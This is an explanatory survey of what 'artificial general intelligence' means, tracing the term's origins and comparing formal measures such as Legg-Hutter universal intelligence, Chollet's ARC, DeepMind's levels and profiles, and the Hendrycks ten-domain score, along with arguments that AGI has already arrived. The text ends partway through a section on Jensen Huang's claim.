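# AGI as a technical target or a marketing term, and how task horizon and other measures of AI progress compare

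## Where the term came from and what it has been used to mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that matches or exceeds humans across most or all cognitive tasks. Several AI companies say they aim to build one, but researchers, executives and critics disagree about what would count. OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026 is one example of this disagreement. Greg Brockman, the company's president, ended the press briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era". *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) reports that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. He named no test for deciding this. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes a report that Brockman, when asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, described the term as a "mission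 concept or spiritual concept".

A definition is operational when it comes with a test and a pass mark, so that two observers applying it would reach the same verdict. Much of the current argument is about whether AGI has, or could have, an operational definition. Of the people who first used the term, one was describing a military danger and another needed a title for a book, so an operational definition was not their concern.

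### Origins

The goal of building artificial general intelligence is much older than the term. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any job a person could. That prediction failed, and funding agencies lost patience with the larger goal. By the 1990s most of the field had turned to specific problems such as speech recognition. Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* dates the term to the mid-20th century too, but Ben Goertzel, a researcher who says he spread it around the world, knows of no use before 1997.

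That use was by Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland, in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper for the Fifth Foresight Conference on Molecular Nanotechnology. He warned that self-replicating factories and advanced AI would upset the military balance between great powers. He used "advanced artificial general intelligence" to mean systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", that can take in general knowledge and reason with it, and that are "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" now requiring a human mind. He added that such systems need not resemble the brain or be conscious. They mattered to him because they could replace people in running a mine or a factory, flying an aircraft, analysing intelligence or planning a battle. People get tired, make mistakes and sometimes refuse to fight, and he thought these limits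 had held back the Cold War arms race.

Gubrud's sentence combines three requirements that later writers separated: a comparison with the human mind, an ability to acquire knowledge, and usefulness across the economy. But his paper had little influence on how the term was later used, because the people who popularised it coined it independently.

In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, Goertzel recalls that around 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on approaches to powerful, broadly capable AI, with the working title "Real AI". He worried that the title would cause offence. As he explained in a 2013 interview for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*, programs built for a single purpose are real AI too. He emailed friends for alternatives, and Shane Legg, who had once worked for him, proposed "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel did not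 love the term, but nobody suggested a better one.

The futurist Ray Kurzweil used an older phrase, "strong AI", for roughly the same idea. Goertzel objected that this phrase implied existing programs were weak, which seemed an unfair description of a chess champion such as Deep Blue. Philosophers also already used it for John Searle's question of whether a machine that behaves as if it has a mind really has one, which Goertzel saw as a second fault. "General intelligence" instead recalled the "g factor" that IQ tests aim to measure. Goertzel acknowledged that the new name had drawbacks too, writing that no real system will ever be completely general and that nobody has an entirely clear idea of what "intelligence" means. Legg and a co-author had collected more than 70 definitions of it.

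Legg, Goertzel and fellow computer scientist Peter Voss brought the term into use in the early 2000s. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, describes it as the rallying term of a small community that had held on to the field's original goal through the "AI winter" of the 1990s, when interest in AI slumped. Goertzel told him that anyone who talked then about building thinking machines looked like "a nutcase". The community's 2006 workshop in Bethesda, Maryland, led to a conference on AGI at the University of Memphis in 2008. The conference has met every year since, and a journal followed in 2009.

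Companies took up the goal soon afterwards. Legg, Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010. Their mission, according to TIME, was to solve intelligence by developing AGI and then use it to solve humanity's problems. OpenAI followed in late 2015, aiming to develop AGI "for the benefit of all" (Goldman, 2025, *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley's latest vibe shift*). Elon Musk's xAI (2023) and the Chinese company DeepSeek adopted the same goal, and Mark Zuckerberg committed Meta to "building full general intelligence". By then investors, lawyers and the press were using the term as well as researchers, and no single group could fix its meaning.

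### How general and how capable

The word "general" originally distinguished AGI from narrow AI, meaning a system built for one kind of task. Deep Blue, for example, played chess better than any human and could do nothing else. Superintelligence means AI far beyond the best humans in nearly all cognitive tasks. These terms involve two separate properties, the range of tasks a system can do and how well it does them, so they don't form a single scale from narrow AI through AGI to superintelligence.

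One property is breadth, how many different kinds of task a system can handle, and the other is level, how well it handles them. Musser contrasts a pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow, with the first large language models (programs trained to predict the next word of a text), which were barely articulate but general. Goertzel had made the same distinction years earlier in a conference paper that formally defined generality separately from degree of intelligence.

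Setting an AGI threshold therefore means deciding how wide a range of tasks to include and how well the system must do on each. Two people can disagree about the same system because one is thinking about the range of tasks and the other about how well it does them. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that many people now use "AGI" to mean what he would call superintelligence. Others, he said, have in mind consciousness or a soul, which Gubrud had expressly left out.

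The two properties tend to merge in discussion for a reason. Gubrud argued that a machine that merely reproduced human intelligence would probably surpass human capability at once, since it would never tire, would have direct access to fast calculation and databases, and could be copied without twenty years of schooling. If he is right, a general system would be at exactly the human level only briefly, or never. The pioneers of AGI did not attach much importance to the human level, which Goertzel calls "an arbitrary point".

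### Three families of definition

Most definitions in use today belong to one of three families, which differ in what they compare with what.

Cognitive definitions compare the machine with a human mind. Voss's version, as Goldman reports it, is a system that could learn to "reliably perform any cognitive task that a competent human can". Because of the word "any", a machine that fails at even one kind of mental task ordinary people can do does not qualify. Goldman notes that the comparison also depends on who counts as competent. Some researchers have since raised the standard from a competent person to a human expert at every task. Recent attempts to score AGI start from psychologists' classifications of human abilities. One example, described by Fortune (2026), is the ten-domain framework from Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and colleagues.

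Economic definitions are based instead on the work a system can do. The best-known example, in OpenAI's Charter, the company's statement of its mission and principles, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* separates this into two conditions. The system must be capable across many kinds of work, and it must do that work without a person directing every step. A program that produces excellent output but needs constant instruction would meet only the first condition.

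The Charter's standard is easier to meet than Voss's in that "most" allows for failures that "any" does not, but harder in that the system has to outperform people, not just equal them. "Most" could refer to the number of occupations, the hours people work or the wages they earn, and these would give different answers. It is also unclear whether physical work counts. Science News reports that definitions of AGI gradually narrowed on this point. Early notions included making coffee and fixing a car, later ones covered whatever a person can do at a computer, and more recent ones cover only most of the economically valuable tasks done at a computer. The definitions narrowed because progress in robotics had lagged behind progress in software.

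Learning-based definitions concern how efficiently a system acquires new abilities rather than what it can already do. The reasoning is that a developer can produce skill at almost any particular task with enough training data, so a strong performance may reflect the training more than the system's intelligence. Joscha Bach, another of the AGI pioneers, told Musser that a truly intelligent system should not need to take in the whole internet. It would be "much more compact than us" and would have "read far less than us", while learning and reasoning better. This standard is above the human level in one respect, which is how much a system learns from limited experience.

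François Chollet, a French computer scientist, built a test around the same concern. His Abstract Reasoning Corpus (ARC-AGI), released in 2019, shows a few examples of coloured squares arranged on a grid, and the test-taker must work out the pattern and produce the next grid. According to Science News, Chollet meant it to assess flexible reasoning and the ability to learn skills outside a model's training.

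The families of definitions partly overlap. Voss's cognitive definition includes some of the learning-based requirement, since it describes a system that could *learn* to perform any task, and a machine that learned as efficiently as Bach would like could presumably learn most jobs. But a system with uneven abilities can meet one definition and not another.

### The same system under each definition

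A model is a trained network that takes in text, images or other data and produces an output. An agent is a model that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a computer. Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra* contrasts earlier systems, which mostly wrote, analysed or suggested, with agents, which fill in forms or update customer records themselves. The harness is the software around the model that gives it tasks, stores its memory and carries out its actions. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems.

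The harness can greatly affect a model's score. In ARC-AGI-3, a later benchmark in Chollet's series, an agent enters an unfamiliar game-like environment without instructions and must work out both the rules and the aim. Astra scored 99.9% in a harness that kept its reasoning from one move to the next. It scored 62.7% in the standard harness, which discards that reasoning after every move so that models from different companies face the same conditions. Business Standard notes that the model was the same in both cases. What "Astra" can do therefore depends partly on the software around it.

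A company could have an AI assistant that drafts contracts, reconciles accounts, writes software and prepares presentations without supervision and better than most professionals in those fields. But the assistant would remember nothing from the previous week, including a client's complaint, a shortcut a colleague demonstrated or an error someone corrected. Researchers call such a profile jagged because it combines very strong performance on some tasks with failure on others that people find easy.

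Someone who applies the Charter's wording could reasonably call this assistant AGI, because it works autonomously and outperforms people at economically valuable work. Whether it meets the definition depends on whether office work that fits within a week amounts to "most" of the work people do for a living. It might if only computer work counts, but the case is much weaker if nursing, building and driving count too.

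The assistant falls well short of Voss's wording because it lacks a competent person's memory of the previous week. A good deal of ordinary mental work depends on such memory, from running a project over several months to training a new colleague. The assistant's excellence at contracts cannot make up for this, because the standard is any cognitive task.

The learning-based definitions are harder to apply. The assistant may master an unfamiliar accounting package within an hour, faster than any new employee. An ARC-style test, which is completed in one sitting, would count that as a success. But by the following week the assistant has lost the skill and must acquire it again, so an observer who thinks of learning as a lasting change would say that it has not learned the package.

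Finally, suppose the company adds a notebook to the harness, and the assistant writes in it every evening and reads it every Monday morning. On the economic definition, this simply improves the results. On the cognitive definition, the observer has to decide whether to judge the model alone, which still remembers nothing, or the model with its notebook, given that competent people rely on notebooks too. On the learning-based definition, much depends on how well written notes can replace practice. A page of instructions is probably enough for an expenses form but may be a poor substitute for six months of dealing with the same difficult client.

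## The case that AGI can be defined and measured

Whether the office assistant in the example above counts as AGI depended on points that one-sentence definitions leave open, such as which tasks to include and whether a notebook is part of the system. Researchers who treat AGI as a scientific target attribute this problem to the short definitions rather than to the concept of AGI. Since 2007 they have published longer definitions that settle many of these points in advance. Two are mathematical formulas, and three rate machines by comparing them with people. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) suggested that a precise definition could help the field advance. He wrote that AI had succeeded mainly at narrow tasks, perhaps because those were the only tasks for which researchers had stated their goal precisely enough to measure progress.

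### Universal intelligence

Shane Legg, who had suggested the term AGI to Goertzel, also helped write the first of these definitions. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, wanted a measure that would apply equally to a person, a dog, a chess computer or a machine unlike anything yet built. They condensed the definitions they had collected into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They then translated each part of it into mathematics:

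Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π), summed over every environment μ in the set E

- π (pi) is the agent, which can be anything that receives information and chooses actions.
- μ (mu) is an environment, such as a game or a maze, which returns an observation and a reward after each action.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could in principle simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
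- V is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment, a number between 0 and 1.
- K is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A row of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it. A record of a trillion coin tosses generally has no description much shorter than itself.
- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's universal intelligence.

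The term 2^(−K) is a weight that halves with each additional bit of complexity. Some weighting is unavoidable because infinitely many environments cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter chose this one to reflect Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation consistent with the evidence is preferable. IQ tests rely on the same principle. When a test asks for the next number in the series 2, 4, 6, 8, the correct answer is 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58 as the next.

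Suppose there were only two environments. In the first, the agent earns rewards by pressing two buttons alternately, and the shortest program describing this game is 3 bits long. The second is chess, at 10 bits. (Real programs would be much longer.) The button game then has a weight of 1/8 and chess a weight of 1/1,024. A simple learning program soon starts alternating and scores 0.9 in the button game but 0 at chess. A chess computer scores the full 1.0 at chess but only 0.2 in the button game, because it cannot adapt. The chess computer has the higher plain average, 0.6 to 0.45. On Legg and Hutter's measure, the learner scores 0.9/8, or about 0.113, more than four times the chess computer's 0.2/8 + 1/1,024, or about 0.026. Legg and Hutter likewise ranked Deep Blue below a basic program that keeps a table of which actions have earned rewards.

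The formula gives a scale but no passing score. AIXI, a theoretical agent that always chooses the best action given what it has seen, is at the top of the scale, but no computer could run it. Legg and Hutter did not know where humans would rank. They thought humans might not score much higher than some learning algorithms, because much of the brain is specialised for processing information from human senses. Researchers would have to measure humans' universal intelligence before using the measure to claim that an AI is "human-level".

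### Skill-acquisition efficiency

Chollet rejects an absolute scale of intelligence. In his view, human intelligence is specialised, much as a very fit person can run, swim and climb but could not survive on Venus. People are good at finding a short route through a few points on a map, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than one of the simplest rules of thumb. He therefore defines intelligence relative to a stated range of tasks, and for AGI he proposes the range that humans can learn.

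His main argument, which also underlies the learning-based definitions, is that skill is poor evidence of a machine's intelligence. It is better evidence in people, because they aren't born knowing how to play chess and have to learn it. Developers can give a program skill, he argues, either by building in knowledge of the task, as the designers of Deep Blue did, or by supplying more training data. He describes a program that stores every situation it has met in a video game along with a good response, then handles each new situation by copying the response to the most similar stored one. With unlimited practice data, it could master any video game without learning anything useful for the next one. OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2, trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. Once the public could play against it, people who were not champions found reliable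 ways to beat it within days. It could also play with only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters.

Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns what it already knows and what it experiences into new skills. In simplified form:

intelligence = average over tasks of [value × skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)]

Skill is the level the system reaches on a task. Priors are the share of a solution that the system had at the start, and experience is the relevant new information it received while learning. Value is how much the evaluator cares about the task. Generalisation difficulty is how much of a good solution is missing from the shortest program that fits the practice examples. In Chollet's example, the practice examples are two points on a line, with −0.75 labelled "false" and 0.15 labelled "true". The shortest rule that fits both is "true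 if above zero", but it fails on a test point at −0.1, which is "true". A longer program that stores both points and copies the label of the nearer one labels the test point correctly. If the shortest rule had also passed the test, generalisation difficulty would be zero, and the task would add nothing to the system's intelligence score however well the system performed.

Dividing by priors plus experience can separate two equally skilled systems. For example, two systems might both reach a skill of 1 on a task with a value of 1 and a generalisation difficulty of 0.5. Both start with priors of 0.1, but the first needs 0.4 units of experience and the second needs 0.9. The first scores 0.5/0.5, or 1, and the second scores 0.5/1.0, or 0.5, although they would tie on a leaderboard that recorded only skill.

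Chollet designed ARC as a practical approximation. Each grid puzzle comes with about three examples and assumes only knowledge close to what humans are born with, such as that objects persist and that small numbers can be added. He kept 200 of the original puzzles private. ARC's design limits priors and experience, but the score is only the share of puzzles solved and does not measure either one. The high scores of recent models therefore do not by themselves show how efficiently those models learned.

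*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it covers everything we intuitively mean by intelligence. Chollet presents his definition as one of many valid ones, not as a complete account, and defends it as one that researchers can act on.

### Levels of AGI

Neither formula sets the score a system must reach to be AGI. *Levels of AGI*, which Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2023, sets explicit thresholds. It classifies systems on a grid of the two properties distinguished earlier, level (here called performance) and breadth (generality). Generality has two columns, narrow and general. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) compares this grid to the standard levels of driving automation.

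*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) lists performance levels for general systems. A "Competent" system performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults across most tasks, an "Expert" system at the 90th and a "Virtuoso" system at the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. General systems of around 2024 had reached only "Emerging", the level below Competent. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, had already reached Virtuoso on the scale for narrow systems.

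The grid replaces a yes-or-no question with stages, so someone can call a chatbot "emerging AGI" without implying that it can replace an engineer. The two columns are a weakness, though. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected to treating generality as either present or absent and proposed five degrees of it. Applying the phrase "most tasks" also requires a list of tasks. A model might write at the 95th percentile of skilled adults and plan long projects at the 30th. Whether it is Competent depends on how many of the listed tasks resemble writing and how many resemble planning.

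### The ten-domain score

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It takes its list of the abilities required from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of mental abilities that psychologists built up over a century by analysing which test results tend to rise and fall together. Most major intelligence tests for individuals now follow this theory. Kevin McGrew, one of the paper's 33 authors, helped develop it.

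The framework has ten domains, each worth 10% of the total score, and a score of 100% means AGI. The tasks are often simple for people. A tester might ask what happens when a glass bottle falls on concrete, or check whether the system can recall the gist of a story it was given earlier. The scores for two OpenAI models were as follows.

| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
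| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 gained most in mathematics, reasoning and hearing. Both models scored zero on long-term memory storage, the ability to retain new information from recent experience. *From Checklists to Clusters* (Reynolds, 2025) points out that many models make up for this with very large context windows (the amount of text a model can consider at once) or by looking up information in an external store. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted to test the underlying ability, not ways around it.

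Both scores are now old, since OpenAI has released stronger models, but later work still uses them. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) takes its figures for a frontier model from the same paper. The 57% is one model's score from 2025, so it doesn't show how far current models are from AGI.

This definition is closer to operational than the others because it describes the tests and sets a pass mark. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the tasks but deliberately did not publish a fixed set of questions, so anyone can assess a system by hand using the best tests available at the time. This makes it harder for developers to train for the test, but two testers may choose different questions and arrive at different totals. Hendrycks and colleagues take a score of 100% to mean human-level cognition, and they do not offer it as a prediction of how much work AI could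 automate.

### What an average hides

A single total can hide large differences between systems. Suppose System A scores 60% in every domain, while System B scores 75% in eight domains and zero in the other two, on-the-spot reasoning and long-term memory storage. Both have a total of 60%.

Suppose a company gives System A and System B each a client to look after for a month. System B writes better letters and makes fewer arithmetical mistakes, but it retains nothing about the client from one week to the next and cannot handle a dispute unlike anything in its training. System A is mediocre at everything, but it remembers last week's complaint and can make some progress on the dispute. System A needs to improve at everything, while System B lacks two abilities entirely and may need a different design to acquire them.

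The systems have equal totals because the total is an arithmetic mean, which lets a strength in one domain compensate for a complete absence in another. Reynolds objects to this with the example of a system that scores 90% for speed and nothing for memory storage. Its speed still adds 9 points to its AGI score, and he doubts that a system unable to retain anything between sessions could be called generally intelligent. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) also starts from the use of the arithmetic mean and proposes a measure based on coherence. If the total were a geometric mean instead, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, a zero in any domain would make it zero. System A would still score 60%, but System B and GPT-5 would both score nothing.

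### Google DeepMind's cognitive profiles

Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, avoid the problem by not computing a total. Legg and Morris are among the authors, and the paper continues the work on *Levels of AGI*. It divides cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic:

- perception
- generation, which covers producing speech, text and actions
- attention
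- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition, or knowledge and control of one's own thinking
- executive functions, such as planning and resisting impulses

The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. The list only partly matches the ten domains of Hendrycks and colleagues. For example, speed makes up a tenth of their score, but Burnell and colleagues measure it separately because it depends partly on hardware and network connections.

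The proposed evaluation has three steps. First, testers give the system a broad set of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private, so that the system cannot have seen the answers in training, and an independent party should check them. Next, a large sample of people does the same tasks under the same conditions, including instructions and access to tools. The sample should be demographically representative of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Finally, the testers calculate the percentage of the sample that the system outperforms on each faculty. The resulting profile of ten values would clearly show System B's two gaps.

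Burnell and colleagues describe three profiles. A system below the human median on any faculty would probably struggle with some real-world tasks. A system above the median on all ten faculties would match at least half the people sampled on each one. A system at the 99th percentile on all ten would match almost anyone in the sample, although the paper recommends further scrutiny before drawing conclusions even from that profile.

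Keeping test tasks private partly answers an objection that Legg and Hutter raised in 2007 to using human intelligence tests on machines. Using such a test assumes that the test-taker is not just a collection of programs written to answer IQ questions. That is safe to assume about a person, but a computer built this way could achieve a respectable IQ and be nearly useless at anything else. Hiding the questions stops developers from preparing for those specific questions but not for that type of question, so Burnell and colleagues also want several formats for each faculty.

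They also answer the notebook question from the earlier example. They propose testing the whole system, including its built-in tools, because companies often do not disclose how the parts work and users never interact with the model on its own. They acknowledge the drawback that a model's measured intelligence then depends on its harness, as if a person became more intelligent when handed a calculator.

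So far this is only a plan for measurement. The paper presents hypothetical profiles and reports large gaps in the available tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced the framework together with a public competition to build the missing evaluations.

### Which humans set the standard

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that "human-level" is not a usable criterion because people differ too much in ability, education, culture and access to tools. This objection applies to all three definitions that rate machines against people. *Levels of AGI* compares them with skilled adults, Hendrycks and colleagues with a well-educated adult, and Burnell and colleagues with adults who have a secondary education. The choice of group can determine the result, because a system that translates contracts better than 95% of adults with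 a secondary education might still be worse than nearly every professional translator.

The objection doesn't affect universal intelligence, which doesn't refer to people. It affects Chollet's definition less than the other three, since he uses humans mainly to set the range of tasks. Majumdar also notes that humans are not general in any formal sense, and Chollet would agree. For him this is a reason to specify the human range of tasks openly instead of claiming universality.

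Defenders of the other definitions can answer that a comparison group is a convention, but one that can be precise. IQ scores also describe how a person performs relative to a larger group, yet Legg and Hutter say that standard intelligence tests are among the most reliable tests in psychology and predict academic success well. Burnell and colleagues come closest to meeting the objection because they specify whom to recruit and under what conditions to test them.

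A harder problem is how to combine the comparisons. If the ten faculties were independent, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all of them. Human abilities are correlated, so the true share is higher, but most people in the sample would still fall short. A machine could therefore fail a test that requires it to beat the median on all ten, while being at least as capable overall as a typical person in the sample.

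### Who chooses the weights

Every definition that combines results from different tasks must specify how much each task counts. Chollet says that the values in his formula are subjective. Legg and Hutter hoped to avoid subjective choices by basing their weights on computation, which is not specific to any culture or species. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects their use of Occam's razor to justify the definition.

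Legg and Hutter admit that the weights also depend on the choice of reference machine, the basic computer for which programs are written, because this choice affects the length of the shortest program. In the earlier example, suppose the reference machine had chess built in as a single command, so that chess needed only 2 bits and the button game needed 6. The learner would then score about 0.014 and the chess computer about 0.253, reversing their order. Legg and Hutter reply that researchers can restrict the choice to very simple reference machines, and that the effect should be small for highly intelligent agents that do well in many environments. They concede that nobody has found an elegant solution.

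Hendrycks and colleagues give their ten domains equal weight to favour breadth. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) uses the same psychological theory but gives half the weight in its generality score to sensory and motor ability. A system with perfect cognitive scores but no sensorimotor ability would score 0.5 out of 1 on that measure, while Hendrycks and colleagues leave out motor skills and touch altogether. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) separates the theory of abilities behind their framework from the later choices about how to adapt the tests to machines and weight the results. The theory predates the dispute about AI, and nobody can quietly drop a domain after seeing a model fail at it.

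GPT-5 scored at least as high as GPT-4 in all ten domains, so its total would be at least as high under any set of weights. The weights also don't change what a system needs to reach 100%, which is full marks in every domain with any weight. But they do determine how far below 100% a system scores. GPT-5's total would fall close to zero with enough weight on memory storage and approach 100% with enough on mathematics. The table is therefore good evidence that GPT-5 was an improvement on GPT-4, but weak evidence that it was 57% of the way to AGI.

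Burnell and colleagues avoid part of this objection by reporting ten results separately, but they still have to choose the faculties and decide how to combine the tasks within each one.

### What no procedure can compute or certify

Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable, which means no program can find the length of the shortest description of every possible object, so nobody can calculate an agent's universal intelligence exactly. Chollet's formula has the same problem because it uses Kolmogorov complexity to define priors, experience and generalisation difficulty. Definitions that rely on human comparisons avoid this problem, since a tester can count how many people a system outperforms.

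Legg and Hutter distinguish between a definition and a test. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no significant regularity, but no one can check a sequence for every possible regularity. Statisticians instead run many separate checks and accept that a pattern might escape them. If the checks were the definition, a patterned sequence built to pass them all would count as random. A test could estimate an agent's intelligence in a similar way, by using a sample of environments and replacing Kolmogorov complexity with a computable measure that also accounts for running time. The C-Test, a set of letter sequences graded by such a measure, has produced sensible results with people, but it covers only prediction and pattern completion, not environments in which the agent has to act.

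Majumdar objects more generally that a claim about AGI has no meaning until someone specifies the family of tasks, how often each task occurs, how to score performance and what resources the agent may use. Without these, he writes, strong claims are "not false but undefined". He also shows that a small change in the mix of tasks can alter the verdict. For example, if the pass mark is 95%, an agent that succeeds at every task except those involving handwritten forms would pass if such tasks made up 5% of the total and fail if they made up 6%.

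This objection is most damaging to *Levels of AGI*, which sets percentiles for "most tasks" without specifying the mix of tasks. It applies partly to Hendrycks and colleagues, who specify the domains but not the exact questions. Chollet already accepts the main point, because he argues that intelligence is always relative to a range of tasks. Legg and Hutter can reply that the weights in their formula specify a distribution once someone chooses a reference machine. All of them could reduce the sensitivity to small changes by publishing success rates for each type of task along with the verdict.

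Majumdar further argues that no computable procedure, including an agent's attempt to certify itself, can correctly certify AGI in every case. Results of this kind go back to the halting problem, the proof that no program can determine, for every program, whether that program will eventually stop. For example, an agent could first run an arbitrary program and then, if that program stops, behave exactly like a known AGI. A perfect certifier would have to determine whether the program stops, which no procedure can do for every program.

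The theorem rules out a procedure that gives the right answer for every conceivable agent. But a tester usually wants an estimate for one agent under a time limit, and can mark it as failing if it doesn't answer in time. If the tester draws 1,000 tasks at random from a stated collection and the agent completes 950, its success rate on the whole collection is probably between about 93.5% and 96.5%. The theorem does not weaken this ordinary statistical evidence. However, the estimate applies only to that collection, so a company that used it to claim AGI would also have to defend its choice of collection.

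## The case that AGI has already arrived

Some people think AI has already crossed any reasonable threshold for AGI, but their reasons differ. Two computer scientists argued in 2023 that language models had become general. Four academics argued in 2026 that the models meet the standard we apply to people. Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Greg Brockman of OpenAI made their claims around the time of product releases.

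### Generality as the threshold

In 2023 Agüera y Arcas and Norvig argued in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* that models such as ChatGPT and Claude had achieved the most important parts of AGI. They compared these models to ENIAC, the 1945 machine that historians now regard as the first general-purpose electronic computer. Later computers were far faster and more reliable, but ENIAC already had the property that mattered, which was that people could program it for many purposes.

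They saw generality in the models' range of topics, tasks, languages and types of input, and above all in what they called instructability. A language model can take on a new task from a description or a few examples, while a narrow system can do only the tasks its engineers had in mind. For instance, a user can ask a model for pairs of opposites with the same number of letters, such as "love" and "hate", although probably nobody trained it to find them.

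The claim is more limited than the essay's title suggests. It covers information tasks that people can do, that can be posed and answered in ordinary language, and that have measurable results. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig also accepted that the models invented court cases, made simple arithmetic mistakes and were not qualified to practise law or medicine despite passing the exams. They thought fixing every such flaw would require a superintelligence. Their standard for AGI was therefore great breadth at a modest level of performance, roughly what *Levels of AGI* calls "Emerging". Someone who accepts all their evidence can still reserve the term AGI for a more capable system.

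Agüera y Arcas has since told Musser why he thinks language was the turning point. Predicting the next word well requires a great deal of knowledge about the world, so a model that masters language can attempt an open-ended range of tasks. A person who loses the ability to speak after brain damage may still play chess or do mathematics, but Agüera y Arcas sees no such clean separation between language and reasoning in the models.

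In their 2023 essay, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig also proposed a rule for handling objections. Critics who say that a particular design cannot work are wrong if a system of that design passes a well-constructed test. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig also reject the demand that an AGI be built in a particular way, because passing the test should be enough. If the test isn't enough, they say, researchers should amend it. This is sensible advice, but it also lets a critic respond to every success by asking for another test.

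### The standard we apply to people

Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks made a more philosophical case in a comment for *Nature* in early 2026. Erika Johnson sets out their argument for the University of California, and Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes parts of it. It runs roughly as follows:

- A system with general intelligence can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, and performs well in fields as different as mathematics, language and practical reasoning.
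- Individual people have general intelligence.
- No individual is free of error or has mastered every field, so general intelligence cannot require either. It also does not require a human-like brain or superhuman ability.
- We recognise general intelligence in other people from what they say and do, without looking inside their heads. We should judge machines in the same way.
- Current language models can hold a conversation and also perform at an expert level, with gold-medal results in olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. We ask for much less from most people.
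- Current language models therefore have general intelligence.

Chen and colleagues describe a further level of evidence, revolutionary scientific discovery, but do not require it because few people reach it.

The most disputed step is inferring intelligence from behaviour. In a comment on the *Daily Nous* article, the philosopher Tim Maudlin imagined an enormous table containing a suitable reply to every possible typed message. The table could pass any typed test, yet nobody would call it intelligent. He also noted that a glance is normally enough to recognise an apple, but not for a shopper who knows that the shop stocks convincing imitations. In the same way, he argued, knowing how engineers built a language model should affect what we infer from its answers.

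The table shows that behaviour cannot define intelligence. Chen and colleagues can accept this because they treat behaviour as evidence that accumulates. The fruit example is harder for them to answer because it concerns that evidence. It gives testers a reason to use problems whose answers a model could not have stored.

Another commenter, Daniel Story, objected that Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by what humans can do, then dismiss the demand for a body as human-centred bias. They point out that Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not reduce his intelligence, and that people would call a disembodied alien intelligent if it answered questions by radio. Story replied that the alien might be intelligent but lack some human cognitive abilities, such as motor control. The words "almost all" leave room to exclude motor control, but the argument then depends on which abilities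 count as minor exceptions.

Poor memory is a more serious objection than poor motor control. Chen and colleagues respond to the complaint that models need far more examples than children do by saying that a chess master who took ten years to learn is as good as one who took a single year. But this doesn't defend a system that fails to retain what it learns, which was why GPT-5 scored zero for long-term memory storage. A commenter, David Duffy, offered a better defence by comparing the models to people with Korsakoff's syndrome, who have severe memory loss but, he said, do not lack general intelligence because of it. That is a good reply if the question is whether the system has a general mind, but it is less helpful to a company that needs someone to look after a client for a year.

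*Turing cycles* (2026) objects that Chen and colleagues switch from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence". This matters because many people now use AGI to mean a system that can do most paid work, which Chen and colleagues' argument does not address.

### Huang and Brockman

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, has said twice that AGI has arrived. In March 2026, the podcaster Lex Fridman gave him an unusual definition of AGI: an AI that could start a technology company and build it up to a value of $1 billion. Fridman asked when this would happen, and whether it might be within five to twenty years. "I think it's now," Huang replied. "I think we've achieved AGI." He added that Fridman had not said the company must stay that valuable (Kahn, 2026, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'*).

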